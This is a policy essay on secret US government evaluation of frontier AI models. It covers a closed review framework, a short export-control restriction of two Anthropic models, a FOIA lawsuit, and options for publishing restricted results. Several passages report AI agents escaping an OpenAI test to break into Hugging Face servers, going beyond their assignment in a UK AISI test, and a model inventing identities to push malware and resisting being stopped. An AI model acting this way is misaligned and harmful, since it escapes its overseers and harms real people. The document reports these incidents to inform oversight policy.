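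The next day, officials previewed the framework for executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that officials didn't plan to publish the framework but planned a public event later that month to promote it.

Companies that weren't invited can't easily volunteer for a review whose terms they haven't read. Semafor reports industry concern that such firms may not take part. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours large companies, and notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. That omission matters less while open models are exempt, but those developers would be badly prepared if officials extended the review to them.

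Secrecy could also make the tests less useful. If only the largest developers take part, the agencies won't see a smaller developer's dangerous model until its release. Officials could fix this by briefing more companies privately, without publishing the framework.

### Earlier closed testing

US agencies had tested AI models in secret before the order. In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. It brought together experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health.

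Almost nothing about the TRAINS taskforce's results is public. NIST's May 2026 announcement mentions the taskforce's feedback but no findings. NIST's seven public reports on models name CAISI or the US and UK institutes as the testers, never TRAINS, though taskforce members may have contributed to some of them. Readers can't tell which findings, if any, came from the taskforce, or whether its advice ever changed a model.

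The nuclear work by Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) led to a more visible result, a classifier that now checks real conversations. According to Anthropic, the NNSA began assessing the company's models for nuclear risk in 2024. It later gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying questions about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The list's level of secrecy allowed Anthropic's engineers to use it to build the classifier. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the classifier was about 96% accurate in early tests.

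The public learned from Anthropic's account how the partners divided the work, what they built and roughly how well it performed. The public didn't learn how much Anthropic's models could have helped someone build a nuclear weapon before the classifier existed, which the NNSA had set out to assess. A researcher could use the account to design a similar safeguard, but not to judge whether nuclear risk is growing from one model to the next.

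Neither project is known to have stopped a release. Secrecy matters more when a test can lead to a restriction, because a company's customers then bear the consequences of a decision they can't examine.

### The restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version open to the public. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the directive gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply and led to the suspension of both models worldwide.

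The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The two accounts are compatible. Export controls can require a licence before foreigners use a technology, and Anthropic probably could not check every user's nationality in ninety minutes, so it would have had to shut out Americans too.

The government later let an undisclosed group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In 18 days it had made two opposite decisions about the same products without publishing a test result to support either. Several explanations are possible, and each would teach researchers something different:

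- Anthropic may have repaired a weakness in its safeguards. Other developers would then want to check their own.
- Further testing may have shown that the risk was smaller than officials thought. The first assessment would then have contained a mistake that other testers could learn to avoid.
- Trusted partners may have used the time to repair their systems, which would be evidence that a short delay can help defenders.
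- The decisions may have depended mostly on politics or negotiation, in which case the tests mattered little.

Transformer's reporting favours the last explanation, but outsiders can't check it without the results. The closest results CAISI has published are its July scores for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and they don't show what worried officials about Mythos 5.

The government may have had a good reason to act before explaining itself. If officials had just learned of a serious flaw, describing it on 12 June could have helped attackers exploit it. That reason was weaker after 30 June, when everyone could use the models again. Without describing an attack, officials could at least have said whether the problem was the model's ability, a failed safeguard or a particular group of users.

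The restriction relied on the government's export-control power. It didn't come from the voluntary framework, which wasn't finished, or from the order, which states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. Protect Democracy says the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and cites a complaint in another lawsuit over the episode. The claim is plausible, but Protect Democracy and the plaintiffs in that lawsuit are all suing the government.

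The episode still affects how voluntary the review is in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually favours light regulation, described it to Semafor as a "de facto licensing regime". Any company that saw Anthropic lose two products in ninety minutes has a strong reason to cooperate, even though there is no threat in any public document against companies that refuse a review.

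### What closed testing does better

Closed testing lets agencies use secret knowledge about weapons and hostile governments, and it lets developers hand over an unreleased model with less fear that a rival will learn its details. The order promises protection for confidential information and intellectual property. The White House has argued that tests related to national security may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. That is a good reason to keep the tests secret but a weaker reason to withhold the rules of the review.

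Early access can also help defenders. If a bank or power company is among the first to get a model that is good at finding software flaws, it can repair some of its systems before attackers get the same help. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should receive better tools. The benefit depends on which partners get access and how much they repair, and the government has disclosed neither.

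Officials can act on a result immediately if they don't have to write it up for publication first, but this only justifies delaying publication. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 and published their findings within a week of its launch, so a short public report needn't take long.

### Errors that outsiders can't find

A classified benchmark can contain faulty tasks, as SWE-bench Verified did, and far fewer people can look for them. A few such tasks can change a decision. Suppose a benchmark has 50 independent hacking tasks, and a model that solves at least 30 counts as covered. A model with a 65% chance of solving each properly built task reaches the threshold about 81% of the time. If faults make five of the tasks impossible, the same model has to solve 30 of the other 45, which it does just under half the time. The agency would miss many models that it meant to cover, and the scores would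 look normal.

The computing budget can have an even larger effect. In UK AISI's tests, models could complete much longer hacking tasks with more tokens, so a model that falls below the NSA's threshold on a small budget could score well above it on a large one. Without knowing the budget, UK AISI or a private evaluator can't tell whether a different result comes from a different model, a different test or a mistake.

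If developers saw their results, they could catch some errors, but they would mostly object when a model was wrongly counted as covered. A company has no reason to complain when its dangerous model wrongly passes, and it may not know that anything went wrong. Outside researchers are the most likely to look for dangerous models that wrongly passed, but they have the least information.

A company may struggle to contest a result. It would need to know which tasks the model solved, what tools it had and whether a person checked the transcripts. If those details are classified, only employees with clearances could see them. The order doesn't describe any way to appeal, though the unpublished framework might.

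Protect Democracy uses an incident from July 2026 to argue that openness helps safety research. AI agents escaped an internal test at OpenAI and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Around six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page report. OpenAI had also invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they published their own analysis, using about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents worked together. Protect Democracy points out in the complaint that researchers now trying to prevent a repeat can't know whether the government's review tests for such behaviour.

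The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI chose to let the investigators in, and an account of a past attack isn't the same as a live weapons test. But the incident involved hacking by a very capable model, and the investigators still found plenty they could publish.

The secrecy may also affect testing abroad. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unanswered whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. UK AISI is now the main government source of public results on American models, so a ban would remove much of the information outsiders still get. In September, UK AISI published results from pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, so the framework evidently hadn't ended all such work, although those tests may have started before it took effect.

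### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy is trying to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request government records. On 7 August 2026 it sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the text of the framework and GOLD EAGLE's terms, which companies are involved, and the legal authority for both.

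Protect Democracy sued the four agencies on 1 September, alleging that they had failed to handle the requests quickly, as the law requires for urgent public matters, and had failed to produce the records. It asked the court to order a search by 15 September and the release of all records not legally exempt by 30 September. It argued that each new model would go through the review under rules nobody could examine in time, and that Congress was about to decide whether to renew a law that protects companies sharing information through GOLD EAGLE.

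Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, GOLD EAGLE's terms, documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority. The agreement may have covered only the search and its timing, since agencies normally keep the right to claim exemptions.

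The government refused to release anything in a letter dated 30 October, which became news on 2 November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying index, which lists each record without revealing its contents. The government found 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

| Record | Date | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
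| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | national security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal government advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | internal government advice |
| 28 emails and letters about trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | national security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The government claims that releasing the material could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it can't separate out any part for release. These are its legal arguments, not findings by a court.

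The national-security exemption applies only to properly classified records, so the claim is hard to reconcile with what the official told reporters on 3 August. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the official implied that the framework was unclassified but said this was no reason to share it with everyone. The official may have spoken loosely, or the government may have classified the framework later. The order calls the benchmarking process classified but doesn't use that word for the framework.

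The claim about internal advice also looks stronger for the draft order than for the framework, because that exemption mainly protects discussion before a decision. The framework was reportedly final, and officials had already previewed it for several companies. A judge could read the documents in private and decide whether the exemptions apply. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in the documents it reviewed.

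In the index, the government identified only one record on the framework's legal basis, the May draft, which includes discussion of authority between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It found no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms. Protect Democracy didn't send its requests to the NSA, CISA or NIST, which may hold more records.

If Protect Democracy won everything it asks for, researchers would still get no test scores. The group states in its complaint that it isn't seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds, and none of the four categories it requests includes an assessment of a model. A win could, however, reveal whether developers see their results, can challenge them, and may share a model with outside testers during the review.

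## Ways to publish part of a restricted evaluation

A government can keep its test questions and working attacks secret and still publish scores, or let people it trusts examine what it doesn't publish. The table compares eight ways to do this from the point of view of a researcher without a security clearance. Its entries are judgements, and arguments for the ones that need them follow the table.

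| Arrangement | Can outsiders learn the result? | Compare models? | Check the method? | Discover an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public scores on secret tasks | yes | yes, if developers submit them | partly | partly |
| UK AISI's selective publication | for some tests | often | partly | sometimes |
| Unclassified summary with a classified annex | in outline | only if the summary has names and scores | very little | rarely |
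| Delayed release | yes, late | yes, but older models | as far as the report allows | yes, late |
| Vetted researchers in a secure setting | if they may publish | if they see several models | only through them | only through them |
| Legislators or inspectors | if they publish | rarely | only through them | mostly interference and broken rules |
| Evaluators inside a company | if their contract allows it | rarely | only through them | only through them |
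| Audit seen by a company or regulator | no | no | no | no |

### Public scores on secret tasks

In July 2026, NIST launched a testing programme called the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST keeps the test data on its own systems so that developers can't train on it. The first three tasks, listed in NIST's *FAQs*, test how well models analyse images. They involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomic data and events in videos.

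Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and in return learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. Anyone who accepts the rules can apply. According to NIST's road map (2026), the programme started with three tests and results for a single model, and should eventually have hundreds of tasks. NIST will test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows.

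NIST promises a public leaderboard for AITE with each model's name, the task, the metric, the score and a measure of uncertainty. CAISI and UK AISI's report on Kimi K3 left out the names of the American models, so AITE would be more open in that respect. The data and the submitted models stay protected as controlled unclassified information, a US category for material that isn't secret but agencies can't freely release.

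AITE and CAISI are both part of NIST, but they are separate. The Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs AITE, and the road map doesn't mention CAISI. NIST (2026) announced AITE on 27 July, seven weeks after news of the 2026 halt, so the halt didn't stop NIST from promising public scores for AI models. But the opening tasks don't measure hacking, help with weapons or the strength of safeguards, so AITE can't yet replace CAISI's reports. NIST also warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. Testing is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad score can choose not to take part.

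Outsiders could check AITE's scoring in a limited way by submitting a model whose score they can predict. On a hypothetical test of 200 four-option questions, a model that guesses at random should score about 25%, and 95% of the time it will score within about 6 points of that. A score of 40% would suggest a fault in the scoring. However, guessing wouldn't reveal mistakes in the answer key, because a random guess is as likely to match a wrong answer in the key as a right one. If 10% of the answers in the key were wrong, a perfect model would score 90%, and outsiders would probably blame the model for the missing points.

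A partner can also publish the scores. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed under an agreement with CAISI. It contains 600 questions about chemistry procedures that someone could use for good or harm. Scale keeps the data secret and has tested about 30 leading models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it might have a harmful use.

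DualChem is closer to CAISI's security work than AITE is, and it came out in October, during the gap in CAISI's reports. However, Scale sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought a 49% stake in the company in 2025. If partners publish instead of CAISI, readers will need to know who chose the models and who could withhold a score.

### UK AISI's selective publication

UK AISI's 2024 policy is to release "a select portion" of its results, which the institute chooses with no set minimum or deadline. AISI says it can't publish the full scope of its research objectives, so outsiders may not know that it tests a particular subject. Unpublished findings can still have an effect, because the institute shares its work with AI companies, national security partners and other governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

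UK AISI never certifies a model as safe. It gives developers feedback without any warranty and takes no responsibility for their release decisions, so readers shouldn't treat the absence of a warning as approval.

Under this policy, AISI has still published named scores for unreleased American models, estimates of how fast hacking ability grows, and much of its software. In June 2026 it began releasing more of the software behind its evaluations, which lets outsiders inspect more of the method without seeing the secret tasks.

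The AI Security Institute also disclosed a serious error of its own in August 2026, when it reported that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people during a hacking test, well beyond their assignment. It paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) explains that the institute then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, supported the work.

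Anthropic published its own review of the incident on 23 October. The model, Mythos 5, had invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malware, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic also found the model very hard to stop once the attack had begun, even after telling it that the developers were real people.

Outsiders can now compare the tester's account with the developer's. The institute's admission is good evidence that a government tester with close ties to the security services can still admit a mistake. It doesn't show how many other mistakes the institute has missed or kept to itself.

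### An unclassified summary with a classified annex

The Pentagon's office for operational testing reports to Congress every year on how new weapons performed in realistic tests. If the report is classified, US law requires the office to submit an unclassified version at the same time.

Those unclassified reports have contained embarrassing results. In January 2020, the public learned that the F-35 fighter had 873 unresolved deficiencies and that the gun on one version was unacceptably inaccurate. The government published this even though an enemy could have made some use of it, which let taxpayers and legislators question the programme without seeing the details of the aircraft's defences.

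The weakness is that officials decide where to divide the report. For its 2021 report, the office also prepared a fuller unclassified version that it didn't release to the public. A watchdog group obtained a copy and complained that the public version left out important problems with the F-35. An AI agency could similarly move awkward results to the annex, even if they contained no secrets.

A useful unclassified summary of a classified hacking test would give the model's name, score, error margin, computing budget and number of attempts. The tasks and successful attacks would go in a classified annex. Researchers could do nothing with a summary that said only that a model "raised concerns". A reviewer with security clearance could sign a statement that the summary matches the annex, which would give readers some protection against a misleading summary.

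### Delayed release

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out about two years after the earliest tests it covers. A delay that long is fine for a study of trends, but it makes a report on a single model much less useful.

UK AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking ability gives a rough idea of the cost. After a delay of t months, a report describes only a fraction of the task length that the best models can then handle:

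fraction = 2^(−t / 4.7)

If the trend continues, the fraction is about 64% after three months, 41% after six months, and 17% after a year. Defenders who relied on a year-old report would prepare for much weaker attackers than they faced.

A delay is also easier to trust if it ends automatically. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw and then normally publishes the details, whether or not the company has fixed it. In 2021, companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. The deadline may not have caused the whole improvement, but it means a company can't keep a flaw secret by never fixing it.

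CAISI's disclosure of the flaws in ChatGPT Agent had no public deadline, so a slower or less willing company than OpenAI could have delayed it indefinitely. An agency could set a default deadline of, say, 60 days after a model's release and require a senior official to sign any extension. Open-weight models would need a different rule for dangerous details, but the agency could usually still publish their scores by the deadline.

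### Vetted researchers in a secure setting

An agency can let a few outsiders examine restricted material and publish their conclusions. OpenAI did this when it let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack. Their report gave the public a second account of the attack, although OpenAI chose the investigators.

The US Census Bureau has a more formal system, in which approved researchers work with confidential records under legal penalties for disclosure. The bureau checks their results before release to make sure nobody can identify a person or business. Economists have used confidential census and tax records on about 20 million Americans to publish estimates of how children from nearly every neighbourhood fared as adults.

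For a secret AI benchmark, a small review could find a lot. If 16% of its tasks were faulty, as in SWE-bench Verified, a reviewer who read 20 tasks chosen at random would meet at least one faulty task with this probability:

1 − 0.84^20 ≈ 97%

The reviewer would also have to recognise the fault, which the experts who first checked SWE-bench Verified often failed to do. Having several reviewers read the same sample independently would help.

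The value of the review depends on who controls what the reviewers publish. The agency can reasonably remove weapons details from their report, but not a finding that its benchmark is broken. At least some of the reviewers should not depend on the agency for funding or future access. A standing panel whose members are publicly named and serve fixed terms would be harder to influence than one the agency assembles for each model.

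### Legislators and inspectors

Legislators can read classified results, and in the United States they can subpoena them. Their staff are less likely to spot a faulty test than to notice that an agency has withheld a report without good reason.

The best-known American example is the Senate Intelligence Committee's investigation into the CIA's interrogation of prisoners. In December 2014, the committee published a summary of more than 500 pages, while the full report of more than 6,700 pages stayed classified. The CIA published a reply that disputed some of the findings. A year later, Congress limited US interrogators to the methods in an army manual. Publication let people outside government read both sides, but the investigation had taken about five years.

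Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US departments, can investigate whether officials interfered with a result. The Commerce Department's inspector general did this in 2020 for the government's weather agency, which, like NIST, is part of that department. In 2019, President Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and local forecasters correctly said that it didn't. The agency then issued an unsigned statement criticising the forecasters. The inspector general reported publicly that the department had run a flawed process and pushed the agency into issuing the statement. The same office could examine who ordered the 2026 halt and what the halt covered, but it couldn't easily judge the quality of CAISI's hacking tests.

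Congress may soon scrutinize AI companies more closely. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats and outside groups plan oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Legislators who read a classified evaluation in private may still be unable to tell anyone what it contains, so their review adds to public evidence only if they publish something.

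### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to placing outside evaluators within the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's commitment came with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urging slower AI development. Altman and other industry leaders agreed with the essay, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

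An evaluator who works inside a company can see things that no benchmark measures, such as a model's behaviour during training or staff warnings that managers ignored. Government testers usually get a nearly finished model for a few weeks. But a company that admits inside evaluators voluntarily can end the arrangement, so those evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Britain's examination of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, shows that a company can fund and host an evaluation without controlling what is published about it. From 2010, Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its equipment. A board chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre later oversaw the work and published a yearly report. In 2019, the board described serious faults in Huawei's software engineering and said it could give only limited assurance that Britain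 could manage the risks.

Anthropic and OpenAI would create something comparable if their evaluators could publish without company approval, apart from a short review for dangerous details. The evaluators would also need to run some of the same tests at both companies. Otherwise, readers might be unable to tell from the two reports which company's model was riskier.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois's S.B. 315 will require large AI developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes it as the first state requirement of its kind. Independent audits are an improvement on companies checking themselves, but a duty to be audited doesn't by itself require a company to publish the auditor's findings.

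The developer always sees an auditor's findings. A law may also require that a regulator receive them, or that the developer publish all or part of them. If only the developer sees an audit, it can fix problems, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. If a regulator sees the audit too, it can act on the findings, but outsiders can judge them only by what the regulator does. If it does nothing, they can't tell whether it found no problem or found one and decided to wait.

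Bank supervision shows how much restricting an evaluation can hide. US supervisors have wide access to banks' internal records but normally keep their findings confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Most depositors and investors learned this only in April, when the Federal Reserve published a review. Secrecy may have been sensible while the bank was open, since news of the warnings could have caused a run, but it also kept outsiders from acting on them.

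Even a published audit may contain no test scores. The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, defines an audit as a review of whether a developer follows the law and has adequate plans for managing catastrophic risk. An auditor could approve a plan without measuring the model's hacking skill. Under the draft, CAISI would analyse the auditors' reports, but Transformer notes that companies wouldn't have to follow the auditors' recommendations. If the Illinois audits take a similar form, researchers will still need published evaluations to compare models.

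Congress could also replace the Illinois law before the audits begin. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill on advanced models, would have brought the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control as introduced in July. In November, the bill's co-author Lori Trahan was reworking it to override only weaker state laws.

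### Bills on testing and publication

No federal law requires CAISI to publish its evaluations. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), the bill that has come closest to addressing CAISI's role, would let the centre's director decide whether to publish them.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, has a clause headed "Optional publication". It says that the director "may" make evaluations public, as the director thinks appropriate. The text also limits what the director could release:

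- Information that a developer gives the centre would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the centre would need the developer's consent to publish it.
- No federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities.
- Publications would go through the review that NIST's laboratories use, as far as the director finds this practicable.

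The text doesn't make clear whether a score counts as the developer's information. CAISI produces the score, but may use a private copy of the model that the developer supplied. A cautious director might ask for the developer's consent before publishing any result from an unreleased model, which would give developers a veto over the reports outsiders most want. The review clause could give CAISI's scientists some protection from political editing, but it doesn't stop an official from telling the director not to publish at all.

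The centre would also report to two congressional committees each year on its budget, its goals, how American models compare with those of foreign adversaries, and new capabilities that may affect national security. These topics don't include the results for each model.

The committee approved the bill unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) dates the vote to 25 June. By mid-September the bill hadn't reached the House floor, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped to combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

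Other proposals would change who tests models or what companies disclose:

| Proposal | What it would do | Who would get the information | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | require developers to publish information about their models, report incidents and accept licensed auditors | the public, for what developers must publish | introduced in July 2026; under revision in November |
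| American AI Security Act | require NSA review before release | NSA and the developer | introduced on 10 November 2026 and sent to committees |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | write CAISI into law and release at least 20 scientific datasets | the public, for the datasets | introduced in the Senate in February 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | require testing under the Energy Department | Congress, in a yearly plan that covers test results | introduced in the Senate in 2025 |

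The FRONTIER Act would give the public the most information about companies, but what a developer writes about its own model can't replace a test by someone else. The Act would sort developers into tiers, and a developer would be in the "large" tier if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

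The American AI Security Act would go furthest on testing. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The article mentions no duty to publish. If there is none, the government could learn much more about dangerous models without researchers learning any more than they do now.

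Congress could require publication by changing a few words in H.R. 9363. It could follow the rule already used for Pentagon weapons tests and require CAISI to produce an unclassified version whenever it completes a classified evaluation of a released model. The bill would also need a deadline, a minimum list of contents and a way for the director to justify an exception. Without these, CAISI could comply by publishing a page with no scores.
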